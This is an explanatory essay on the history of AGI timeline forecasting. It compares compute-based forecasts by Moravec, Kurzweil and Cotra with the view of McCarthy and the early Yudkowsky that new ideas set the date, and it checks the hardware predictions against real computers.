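# Compute forecasters and insight theorists: who anticipated deep learning

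## The quantities behind a forecast date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a computer system that matches humans at most intellectual work. Since the 1970s, people who think about its arrival have disagreed over whether anyone can date it, even roughly. Compute forecasters think they can, by estimating how much calculation a human-level machine would need, usually from the brain, and extending the trend in computing power until it reaches that amount. Insight theorists think AGI requires ideas that nobody has had yet. They argue that the amount of calculation a machine needs depends on how well its designers understand what they are building, which nobody can measure by studying the brain or extending a trend.

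The roboticist Hans Moravec stated the compute forecaster's position in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998): "The arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power." Eliezer Yudkowsky took the opposing view in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), writing that "we know almost nothing" about how much computing power AGI would require at a given state of knowledge. Both camps existed before deep learning took over AI research in the 2010s. Developers now use deep learning to build nearly all leading AI systems, so its rise is a natural test of which camp understood the problem better.

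### Totals and speeds

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses "compute" to mean the chips, software and infrastructure that AI developers need, and adds in a footnote that the word can also mean the number of calculations a processor can perform. Forecasters nearly always mean the calculations themselves, which they count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point.

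Some people use the same word for a total number of operations and for a speed. According to *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021), many papers, particularly in computer vision, write FLOPS, the usual abbreviation for operations per second, when they mean a number of operations. Writing FLOP for the total and FLOP/s for the speed avoids this confusion. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on national competition in AI, treats the total as a stock and the speed as a flow, like the water in a bath and the water coming out of the tap. A machine that runs at one petaFLOP/s, or 10^15 operations per second, performs 86,400 petaFLOP in a day, because a day has 86,400 seconds.

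Comparisons with the brain usually start with its processing speed. Moravec put the brain at 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), or 10^14 instructions per second. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, guessed that a sufficiently capable AI model would use about 10^16 FLOP for each second of human-speed thinking. Modern AI systems also need computation to learn, which forecasters state as a total.

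### Training and inference

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, loosely inspired by neurons and arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights, with a few similar numbers, are the network's parameters. An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets them during training. It runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and repeats the process an enormous number of times. Researchers call this procedure gradient descent, and they call the field deep learning when the networks have many layers. Bengio and colleagues explain that in an image model, the first layers might learn to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. The designers of older, rule-based AI had to specify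 such features by hand.

Inference is the use of the finished model. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, shows how much more computation training takes than processing a single token (a word or a piece of one). It has on the order of 10^11 parameters, and each is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so processing a token takes something like 2 × 10^11 FLOP. Training took about 10^23 FLOP, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). The same amount of computation could have produced hundreds of billions of tokens of output. In an earlier essay, *Biological Anchors* (2022), Alexander wrote that training GPT-3 on the kind of medium-sized computer that can run it would take between tens and hundreds of years.

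A forecaster who overlooks training can go badly wrong. Alexander pointed to a Japanese supercomputer capable of 10^17 FLOP/s, ten times Cotra's central guess for the speed needed to run a human-level model. By that measure, the hardware for human-level AI already existed. But Cotra's main estimates for training such a model with 2020 methods ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending on the kind of task it had to learn. At 10^17 FLOP/s, even the lowest estimate would take about three million years. Moravec's forecast compared computing speeds, while Cotra's compared total amounts of computation, and the two methods may give dates decades apart.

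Bengio and colleagues note that developers have recently got more of their improvements by letting models compute for longer when they are used. Training compute alone therefore no longer captures everything that compute contributes to a model's performance.

### What the date is a date of

Cotra's date is for "transformative AI", a different target from Moravec's intelligent machines or Yudkowsky's AGI. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) repeated the foundation's definition, AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and complained that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. According to Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Cotra counts AI as transformative if it drives gross world product to grow by 20 to 30 per cent a year, about ten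 times the present rate.

That defines transformative AI by its effects. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra spoke of "a software program or set of software programs", and a set of programs could presumably transform the economy without any one of them matching a human in every area. A machine might also match humans at most intellectual work some years before growth statistics showed the effect. So a forecast of transformative AI is not quite a forecast of AGI, and a critic who judges one as if it were the other should allow some margin for the difference.

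### The crossing-date formula

Compute appeals to forecasters partly because they can measure it. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a visual guide to Cotra's report, her framework treats compute as a key bottleneck, which lets forecasters substitute a concrete quantity for the much vaguer question of when the technology will arrive.

The arithmetic is short. Let C be the compute available now, R the compute that AGI requires, and g the factor by which available compute grows each year. After t years the available compute is C multiplied by g, t times over. The forecast date is the moment when that equals R:

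C × g^t = R

Taking logarithms and solving for t gives the wait in years:

t = log(R/C) / log(g)

Suppose that AGI needs a million times more compute than anyone has today, and that the supply grows fourfold every year. Dividing the base-10 logarithm of a million, which is 6, by that of 4, which is about 0.6, gives a wait of about 10 years. If the requirement is really a thousand times larger than the forecaster estimated, the gap is a billion and the wait is about 15 years, five years longer. If the original estimate was right but compute only doubles each year, the wait is about 20 years.

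| Gap between R and C | Compute doubles yearly | Grows fourfold yearly | Grows tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 10 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| A million | 20 years | 10 years | 6 years |
| A billion | 30 years | 15 years | 9 years |
| A trillion | 40 years | 20 years | 12 years |

If the true requirement is k times the estimate R, the date moves by log(k)/log(g) years, however far off it was. Even a large error in R therefore moves the date relatively little, which is the compute forecaster's best reply to the complaint that estimates of the brain are crude. In Yudkowsky's essay, written as a dialogue, an imaginary Moravec says he may be off by a factor of ten in one figure or another, but two such errors in the same direction would move his date by only seven years or so. That is about right if computing power doubles every year, but if it doubles every eighteen months,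 the shift is about ten years. An error in g scales the whole wait, so it matters more the further off the date is.

Forecasters have traditionally based g on Moore's law, originally the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. They use the term loosely for the falling price of calculation. In some versions, Alexander writes, the price halves every eighteen months, though by 2022 about two and a half years seemed closer. If only the price changed, a millionfold gap would take 30 years to close at the faster pace and 50 at the slower one. But a developer can also spend more money or train a single model for longer, and these have mattered a great deal for the largest models. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train those models has grown about fivefold a year, far faster than any version of Moore's law.

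Better algorithms reduce R. If researchers find a way to get the same performance from half the compute, R halves, and a forecaster can treat this as though C had doubled. Forecasters usually call the fall in R algorithmic progress, and compute adjusted for it effective compute. If compute doubles each year and R halves each year, g is 4. According to Alexander, Cotra's report used a growth rate for effective compute of 3.6-fold a year, while the real figure was 10.7-fold. Putting the larger number into the formula cuts any wait nearly in half.

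### When R is unknown

An insight theorist can accept all of this arithmetic and still reject the date, because the formula gives an answer only if R is a definite number that somebody can estimate. Yudkowsky describes the timing of AGI as depending on three things: the computing power available over time, the progress of knowledge about cognition and algorithms, and the function that gives how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Only the first follows a steady trend. R changes with what researchers know, and nobody knows the function that relates the two.

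He illustrates this with a mock law that the minimum IQ required to destroy the Earth drops by one point every eighteen months. Even someone certain of the law could not use it to predict when the world will end without also knowing today's minimum.

Alexander illustrates this with a parody in which a Victorian scientist tries to predict when people will build ships that travel through space. The scientist reasons that the moon already travels through space, so a spaceship must be about as big as the moon, which he puts at 350,000 metres across (a tenth of the true figure). The largest ship of 1858 is about 200 metres long, and ship length doubles every 18 years. The gap is a factor of 1,750, or 10.8 doublings, so he predicts spaceships in 2052. Alexander fudged the numbers to match the median date in Cotra's report. The scientist's arithmetic is correct, but his R has nothing to do with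 space travel.

The comparison is a little unfair to compute, because extra calculation can make up for some missing understanding, whereas lengthening a ship brings it no closer to leaving the Earth. Alexander's example is the board game Go, which a program could in principle play by searching the entire tree of possible moves. That would take vastly more compute than exists in the world, but almost no insight into Go. So some R probably exists even for a fairly ignorant civilisation, though it may be too large to matter. The formula can still give a useful date if the uncertainty in R is limited. The seven orders of magnitude between 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP come to about twelve years at fourfold annual growth, which is acceptable in a forecast, but thirty orders of magnitude would come to about fifty years, too wide a range for the date to be of much use.

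A more cautious compute forecaster can treat the crossing date as a soft upper bound, meaning that AGI is probably possible by then but may come earlier. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher whose comment Alexander reprints, argued that machines will match the brain when they have the same compute if the brain's algorithm is the best possible, and sooner if it isn't. But this argument assumes that researchers reliably find a good algorithm soon after the hardware for it appears, which an insight theorist has no reason to accept.

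### Four senses of "anticipating"

Anticipating deep learning can mean at least four things: foreseeing when machines would reach some level of ability, what hardware would be available by then, the method of training large neural networks by gradient descent, or how much such networks would improve as developers gave them more compute and data. Each should be judged separately, because a forecaster can easily be right about one and wrong about another. For example, Moravec expected in 1988 that supercomputers would reach his estimate of the brain's speed by about 2010, and that human-level AI would arrive with them. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI had not arrived by 2010.

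## Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates from the price of computing

Moravec came to the compute view through robot vision. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled working on simple stereoscopic vision at Stanford in the early 1970s and soon realizing that the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to do even that in real time. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theory.

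Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, described how slow machines limited his own research. He was writing a program to steer a vehicle around obstacles with a television camera, and it took several minutes to process each frame. He often needed tens of frames to tell whether a change had helped, which meant hours of waiting. Many of the ideas he wanted to try were impractical because they would have slowed the program by another factor of ten or a hundred. He argued from this experience that researchers find good methods by trying out bad ones, and that cheap computing lets them try more. He compared AI with flight, where a weak engine makes everything "heartbreakingly difficult" but with enough power a shingle will fly, and engineers can refine the aerodynamics once they have some poor aeroplanes to learn from.

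### Estimating the brain

In the early 1970s, Moravec first estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^12 operations per second by comparing the number of switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits. In the 1978 essay he assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to fire or stay silent once every millisecond, and arrived at 4 × 10^13 bits per second. By the same measure the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, processed about 10^7 at most, so he put the gap at roughly a millionfold.

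By the mid-1980s he had a better method, which started from the retina. Neuroscientists understand the retina unusually well, and robot-vision programs do some of the same work. A human retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

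Moravec scaled his estimate for the retina up to the whole brain by comparing their sizes. In *Mind Children* (1988), he compared numbers of neurons and got 10^13 operations per second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he compared volumes instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. By volume the brain is about 100,000 times larger, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. His estimate rose tenfold entirely because of this change, since his figure for the retina stayed the same.

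He meant the estimate for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. It works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he conceded was probably too few to simulate a real neuron.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess. That was a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. But he had no separate evidence for that efficiency, and he could have made a brain estimate ten times higher or lower fit the result by assuming a different one.

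To turn 100 million MIPS into a date, Moravec also needed a price. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the target, but he thought nobody would tie up a $20 million machine "to develop one ersatz-human" when people were plentiful. He expected humanlike machines to make economic sense once their computers cost about $1,000. Personal computers had just passed 100 MIPS, so they were still short by a factor of a million. He believed computing power was doubling every year, after doubling every 18 months in the 1980s and every two years before that. At those rates, closing the gap would take 20, 30 or 40 years respectively. His forecast that home computers would get there "before 2030" therefore allowed for a considerable slowdown.

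### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

In 1998 Moravec expected intelligent machines within the next few decades, despite the objection that AI had made little progress in half a century. He argued that for thirty of those years nobody had tested whether more computing power would improve AI. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS, which he rated as barely equal to an insect.

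Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, blamed shrinking budgets for the lack of growth in the computing power available to AI programs before 1990. Defence money after Sputnik gave AI researchers of the mid-1960s access to $10 million supercomputers. In the 1970s they had $1 million machines, in the early 1980s $100,000 minicomputers, and by the late 1980s $10,000 workstations. Laboratories' budgets for each machine fell about as fast as the price of computing. After 1990 the power available to individual programs began to double every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs that read text and recognised speech began to work.

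Chess was the main exception. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, and chess programs kept improving while the rest of AI stalled. Moravec gave some credit to "a handful of good ideas", but more to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore. This is the closest he came to a controlled comparison, and it supports his view, though brute-force search helps more in chess than in most problems.

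Moravec also noticed that faster computers favoured programs that learned from examples. When common computers ran at 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text used hand-built feature detectors. Past 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and he expected learning of all sorts to matter more as computers grew more powerful. He described a division of labour much like today's, in which big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times more powerful than a robot's own, would work through large training sets and manufacturers would copy the results into every robot.

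Moravec did not expect neural networks to do the learning, however. In a 1998 reply to a critic, he wrote that designs "more situation-specialized than neural nets" seemed much superior for robots. He argued that the brain has to rely on shallow masses of very slow components, while a robot has fast serial processors. Reviewing *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in 1990, Roger Penrose remarked that Moravec discussed machines that learn from experience without specifically mentioning neural networks. Moravec thus anticipated large-scale training on examples, a good part of deep learning, but favored other designs over the neural networks that made it work.

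### Hanson, Sandberg and the missing discoveries

The economist Robin Hanson responded to Moravec's 1998 paper in the journal that published it (Hanson 1998, *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*). He thought the paper might make him much more hopeful about AI, but he also raised a problem that Moravec never quite dealt with. Many AI researchers had long avoided chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition because they thought processor speed was the limit in those fields. They had chosen problems where they thought the limit was how much a program had to know about the world. If they were right, Moravec had picked his evidence from the fields where compute was bound to matter most.

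Moravec answered that McCarthy and other pioneers had made a "giant mistake" by trying to reach full intelligence by "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought". Most intuition is unconscious, he wrote, and needs trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec conceded that if a few researchers received 100 trillion operations per second overnight, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore", but he thought that computing power determined the rate of progress under the conditions of the time. An insight theorist could accept this and still doubt that compute would be the scarcest input thirty years later.

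Hanson also asked whose computer mattered. If progress depended on the typical researcher's machine, a government could speed it up by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. Moravec took up this idea in a small model. He assumed 1,000 researchers, each costing $100,000 a year and using a workstation that costs the same. The workstation starts at 100 MIPS, the price of computing halves every year, and AI needs 100 million MIPS, so AI arrives in year 20. If 500 researchers share the same computing budget, each has twice the power and AI arrives in year 19. With 125 researchers it arrives in year 17, and with ten, each using a $10 million supercomputer, in year 14.

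Cutting the field from a thousand researchers to ten therefore gains six years, provided the ten make every discovery that the thousand would have made. Moravec doubted that they could, because many contributions depend on luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson pointed out that the model did not specify how many trials AI would take, what each would cost, or how the number of trials would vary with the number of researchers. Insight theorists care about these quantities. Moravec's model gives a date only because he assumed that the discoveries would be ready when the hardware was.

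Wlodzislaw Duch, who worked on computational intelligence, raised a related objection, that machines needed the right structure as well as speed. The fifth-generation computer project had stressed how many logical inferences its machines would perform per second, and little had come of it. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, while by his estimate AI researchers had been working with a hundred-millionfold deficit in computing power. This is a good argument that the early programs could not have succeeded, but it doesn't show how long researchers would take to find the right structure once the deficit had gone.

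Anders Sandberg, another commentator, questioned the brain estimate itself. The retina is a thin, highly specialised sheet, he wrote, and may be a poor guide to the dense three-dimensional cortex. He offered a different count:

- The cortex contains about 10^8 columns, each a group of around 100 neurons that represents a single state.
- If each column connects to 1 per cent of the others, there are about 10^14 links.
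- At 100 spikes per second along each link, the cortex handles 10^16 events per second.
- At one instruction per event, that is 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

Sandberg also noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and concluded that Moravec's estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. This is backwards, since a smaller ratio gives a smaller estimate for the brain. Moravec replied that counting spikes measures the brain's effort, when only the final computation matters. Neither could show that the other was wrong, but a hundredfold difference in the estimate moves the date by only seven to ten years.

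### Did Moravec predict AI for 2010?

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* opens with an imaginary Moravec in 1988 who has just projected strong AI for "2010 or thereabouts". In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called this uncharitable and probably a misreading, and quoted the sentence from *Mind Children* that he took to be its source. Moravec wrote there that, if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would match the brain's 10 teraops (10^13 operations per second) before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030.

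The sentence is about hardware. Christiano thought the surrounding text implied transformative effects between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars. The essayist Gwern Branwen read Moravec as arguing in the 1998 paper that serious research could begin only once cheap compute was available. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have revised his argument between 1988 and 1998, after seeing his earlier prediction become less likely.

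People who reviewed the book when it was new did not find a 2010 forecast in it either. Kirkus Reviews (1988) quoted its opening claim: "I believe that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years." Penrose took Moravec to be forecasting practical robots with "human equivalence" in forty years. Moravec's later account agrees with them. By the mid-1980s, he recalled, even a supercomputer for AI seemed unlikely, so he looked ahead to a cheap machine in about 2020 or 2030. (He remembered its price as $10,000, though the book has $1,000.)

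Yudkowsky's date depends on AI arriving as soon as any computer matches the brain, but Moravec did not expect researchers to get the first such computer. He had come much closer to such a forecast in 1978, when he wrote that if software kept pace with hardware, machines able to think as well as humans would begin to appear in ten years.

| When he wrote or spoke | Brain-scale hardware | Human-level machines |
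|---|---|---|
| 1978 | About 1988, for $1 million | From about 1988, if software keeps pace |
| 1988 | $10 million supercomputer before 2010; $1,000 computer by 2030 | Common by about 2038 |
| 1995 | No separate date | Better than people at every job by 2040 |
| 1998 | Home computers before 2030 | "Around 2020" in the commentary; 2040 in his book |

The 1995 date comes from a Wired interview, preserved in a collection of predictions at Elon University. The two dates from 1998 are harder to reconcile. In the commentary, Moravec said he was happy "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020", while the publisher's description of *Robot* (Moravec, 1998) gives 2040 for human-level machines and 2050 for machines that surpass people. The 2020 remark was an aside, so 2040 is the fairer date to judge him by. His predictions about hardware were much more consistent than his predictions about what it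 would lead to.

### Kurzweil's version

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had built early reading machines, brought the same kind of argument to a far larger audience. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he assumed that the brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection performs 200 calculations per second, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. That is 200 times Moravec's figure and close to Sandberg's. In a 2001 essay, he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2023.

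Kurzweil gave two later dates. He predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. He set the Singularity, his name for a profound transformation of human capability as people merge with far more powerful machine intelligence, at 2045. Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Still Says He Will Merge With AI* describes an interview in which Kurzweil, then 76, pointed to a graph of exponential growth in computing power and repeated that humanity would merge with AI by 2045.

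The two men differed more over where the software would come from. Moravec expected engineers to retrace animal evolution by trial and error. He estimated that evolution had produced human intelligence in at most about 10^18 survival experiments, and concluded that the search was feasible. Engineers could also shorten it by looking at the solutions evolution had found. Kurzweil relied much more on those solutions. He expected brain scanning to improve exponentially too, until researchers could work out the brain's methods region by region and reproduce them. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012) he described the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, as a hierarchy of some 300 million pattern recognisers.

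Kurzweil answers the insight theorist more directly, because he also forecasts when the missing ideas will arrive. His proposal works only if understanding of the brain improves about as fast as the scans do, and a detailed map of a brain region may still leave researchers unsure what the region computes.

### The hardware forecasts against real machines

The insight theorists largely accepted the hardware projections. McCarthy refereed the manuscript of *Mind Children* for Harvard University Press and recommended publication. In his notes, *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), he called the extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate".

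Moravec's first hardware forecast was badly wrong. In 1978 he expected that within ten years $1 million would buy the equivalent of a million small computers, each a little less powerful than a PDP-10. That works out to about a dollar for less than 1 MIPS. He assumed that prices would fall a hundredfold in five years as cheap processors began to sell to a mass market, and then tenfold in the next five. By his own later figures, 1 MIPS still cost $1,000 in 1990.

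The 1988 forecast did much better. Yudkowsky gave Moravec credit for it and dated the first supercomputer with 10^13 operations per second to 2008, but Moravec had reported in 2004 that several already existed. One, at Virginia Tech, was built from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million, earlier and at a lower price than the book had predicted. The $1,000 version also came early, if a graphics card counts. Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, which could perform about 1.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s, went on sale for $699 in 2017, thirteen years before Moravec's date.

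Moravec's 1998 target was ten times higher. Nvidia's $2,000 RTX 5090 reached it in 2025, at about 10^14 FLOP/s in standard 32-bit arithmetic. Cheaper cards had reached it by about 2020 with the less precise arithmetic that is adequate for neural networks. If we count one instruction as one FLOP, which is a rough equivalence, the computing power that $1,000 buys grew about 500,000-fold between 1997 and 2025, doubling about every 18 months. Moravec wrongly expected the yearly doubling of the late 1990s to continue or even speed up, but his deadline was late enough to be met despite the slower growth.

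Kurzweil overestimated how much computing $1,000 would buy in 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, the fastest consumer card on sale that year, had a list price of $1,599 and delivered about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s per $1,000, roughly 1/400 of his figure. Counting low-precision operations raises that to about 1/50. In another comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman wrote that both forecasters, like the computer industry generally, were surprised by the end of Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors could run faster without making the chip hotter. It broke down in the mid-2000s.

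Moravec's success also depended on graphics cards. His forecasts were for general-purpose computers, and an ordinary processor at these prices is still far slower. In 1998 another commentator, the systems architect Dan Clemmensen, suggested that specialised hardware might bring human-level computing sooner. Moravec agreed that it sometimes helped and gave graphics hardware as an example, but he thought that "even there the advantage may be fleeting".

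## Why McCarthy and the early Yudkowsky expected ideas to set the date

McCarthy did not much dispute Moravec's hardware curves, because he thought AI researchers already had enough hardware and were short of theory. Moravec recalled him joking that the missing breakthroughs would take "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Guillén Torres's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence* gives a longer version, dated to 1978, in which McCarthy asked for 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects.

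McCarthy still held this view three decades later. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough, if only people had known how to program them. By Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, those computers were too slow by a factor of a hundred million.

Moravec saw computer chess as evidence of what faster computers could do, but McCarthy thought that when a computer needs a great deal of calculation to match a person, its designers don't understand the mechanisms the task requires. The Russian researcher Alexander Kronrod had called chess the fruit fly of AI, a simple case from which scientists might learn general principles. McCarthy complained that chess programmers had instead concentrated on winning, like geneticists who breed fruit flies for racing.

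### Ideas as a substitute for computing power

The mutilated checkerboard, one of McCarthy's favourite puzzles, illustrates what he meant by understanding. McCarthy (2004) listed it in the slides for a talk as a test of creative problem-solving. Two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes. A program that tries arrangements one by one has to go through an enormous number before it can report failure, and a slightly larger board takes far longer. But each domino covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and only 30 of the other, so the dominoes can't cover them all. The same proof works for a board of any even size and takes a few seconds.

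An example from chess shows how much hardware progress a single idea can replace. With 35 legal moves at each turn, a program that looks eight moves ahead, counting both players' moves, must examine about 2.25 trillion positions. In the 1950s McCarthy and several others came up with a shortcut, now called alpha-beta pruning. The program abandons a line of play as soon as it finds one reply that makes the line worse than an option it already has. If it happens to look at the best moves first, it needs to examine only about 3 million positions, and it chooses the same move as the full search. That is a 750,000-fold saving, which hardware would take 29 years to match if computing power doubled every eighteen months.

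In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argued that the brain, the only general intelligence anyone has examined, proves what is possible without setting a limit on such savings. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can fit only about a hundred sequential steps into a quick act of perception. It compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. A fast processor can do the work of a thousand slow ones in turn, but they often can't do its work, because each step may need the result of the step before. A designer with fast chips therefore has options that evolution lacked. Yudkowsky added that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit at its temperature, and that the mental machinery for general intelligence is much younger than neurons, so evolution has had less time to refine it.

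This makes it very plausible that some program could match a person with less computation than the brain uses. It doesn't follow that anyone would find the program, or that it would run on a machine from 1977. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a reply to Yudkowsky's later work, offers video games as a counterexample. Programmers exhausted the possibilities of each generation of gaming hardware within a few years, and even the cleverest engineer is unlikely to get a modern game engine running on an Atari 2600, a console from 1977. At a million operations per second, McCarthy's hardware would take more than two days to process a single token with GPT-3, even ignoring the lack of memory. McCarthy could have replied that GPT-3 uses more computation than it needs to, but nobody has written an equivalent program efficient enough for his hardware.

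Also, good ideas can save computation without setting the date. They set the date only if cruder methods fail even with much more computing power, and McCarthy's examples don't establish this. A search program eventually solves the checkerboard puzzle too, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

### McCarthy's range of 5 to 500 years

McCarthy had once been more hopeful. According to Moravec, whose account Open Philanthropy (2016) included in a review of early forecasts, McCarthy founded his Stanford laboratory in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. By the 1980s he was refusing to give a date. In his written interview answers in *AI: The Second Wave*, McCarthy (1987) said that human-level programs would take "between 5 and 500 years". He pointed out that biologists took a hundred years to get from Mendel to the genetic code, and said that AI had conceptual problems nobody had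 yet formulated.

McCarthy did give dates for things he thought researchers already understood. In the same answers, he expected industrial robots with vision and programs that classify cases by rules of thumb to become economically important within five to ten years, and he doubted that household servant robots would appear within fifty. This division is sensible because an engineer can estimate how long it will take to apply a known principle, but not when someone will discover a new one.

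McCarthy also thought the missing principles might look obvious afterwards, which makes their arrival even harder to predict. In a recorded talk, *AI will be simple*, he imagined a textbook written once AI had succeeded, perhaps after 200 years. The hardest part to write would be explaining why nobody had thought of it earlier. Leibniz, he said, invented binary numbers but not propositional calculus, the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not", which George Boole invented 150 years later.

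Kurzweil's dates annoyed McCarthy. Responding to a Kurzweil essay in *The Reality Club* (Sawyer and McCarthy 2002), he agreed that human-level AI would come and would revolutionize society, but he objected to putting a date on it because it required fundamental conceptual advances. He called Kurzweil a cheerleader, along with Moravec and the nanotechnology theorist K. Eric Drexler. He again offered five years or 500, though he doubted it would take 500. In the 2004 slides, he gave the same two numbers and answered "No" to the question of whether there is a Moore's law for AI.

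McCarthy's range of 5 to 500 years stayed the same for seventeen years, while computers became thousands of times faster. It was also wide enough to be compatible with almost any forecast. If we spread the probability evenly over the years from 1992 to 2487, human-level AI had about a 7 per cent chance of arriving before 2027. If we spread it evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that a wait of 5 to 50 years is as likely as one of 50 to 500, the chance rises to 45 per cent. A planner would act quite differently on those two numbers, and McCarthy gave no reason to prefer either.

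### Yudkowsky's early dates

Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist born in 1979, began as a compute forecaster of sorts. His essay *Staring into the Singularity*, first published in 1996 and later revised, started from the rule that computing speed doubles every two years when humans do the research. Once AIs do the research, and run on the computers they improve, each doubling takes half as long as the last: two years, then one year, then six months. The infinite series adds up to four years. Papworth's 2005 blog post *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* quoted the next step, in which Yudkowsky used current computing speeds, the doubling time and an estimate of the brain's raw processing power to arrive at 2021. He added that he would like to do it sooner.

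Yudkowsky gave different dates in different statements. In a message to a mailing list of technological optimists, *The Extropian T-Shirt*, Yudkowsky (1999) offered to share the artwork for his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt. That October, another message, *The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999), gave a "hoped-for timeline" in which his future institute would test an AI in July 2007 on spare computing power donated from around the world. But he also wrote in 1999 that "the most realistic estimate for a seed AI transcendence is 2020". A seed AI is a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and improves its own design until it is more intelligent.

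In *The Plan to Singularity*, a long strategy document, Yudkowsky (1999) estimated that if work continued at its current pace, nanotechnology would arrive in about 2010, AI in 2020 and the uploading of human minds in 2040. He feared that a war fought with nanotechnology would destroy humanity, so he wanted AI first, by 2010 or preferably 2005. These earlier dates for AI were therefore mostly targets rather than forecasts.

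By then Yudkowsky was already an insight theorist about method. He wrote that building a mind would take a tremendous amount of brilliant design work, not "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". He thought earlier researchers had believed in simple principles because their computers could run nothing else. He most admired Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, a program that invented and revised its own rules of thumb, and he concluded from Lenat's papers that the main talent required was a willingness to write every feature the program needed. He quoted McCarthy's list of Einsteins and Maxwells and hoped to supply part of it himself. But McCarthy expected the missing ideas to be a few principles that would seem simple in hindsight, while Yudkowsky expected an intricate design too large for any one project to build.

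Yudkowsky did keep brute force as a fallback. If nanotechnology came first, it would provide far more powerful computers, and a crude seed AI might make up for its lack of intelligence by searching more widely. He wrote that Deep Blue had examined two billion moves a second (the correct figure is about 200 million) to Kasparov's two, so it was perhaps a billionth as smart and still won. He wasn't sure this approach could reach human intelligence, but he thought evolutionary history made it "worth a shot".

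In 2000 Yudkowsky added a note to the plan saying that he now understood seed AI better, and that a small private team might be able to build one with fewer resources than he had assumed. Within about a year, he had cut his estimate of what AI required, without any change in hardware or neuroscience. A forecaster who relied on his estimates would have had to start again, whether or not he had really learned something.

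### Why he gave up hardware dates

Yudkowsky later disowned everything he had written up to 2002. In a 2021 essay, he counted his own teenage forecast among the failures of biology-based forecasting. He added it reluctantly, after Muehlhauser read a draft and said he ought to acknowledge it. He was reluctant because he didn't want readers to think he was dismissing other forecasters merely because he had once been wrong.

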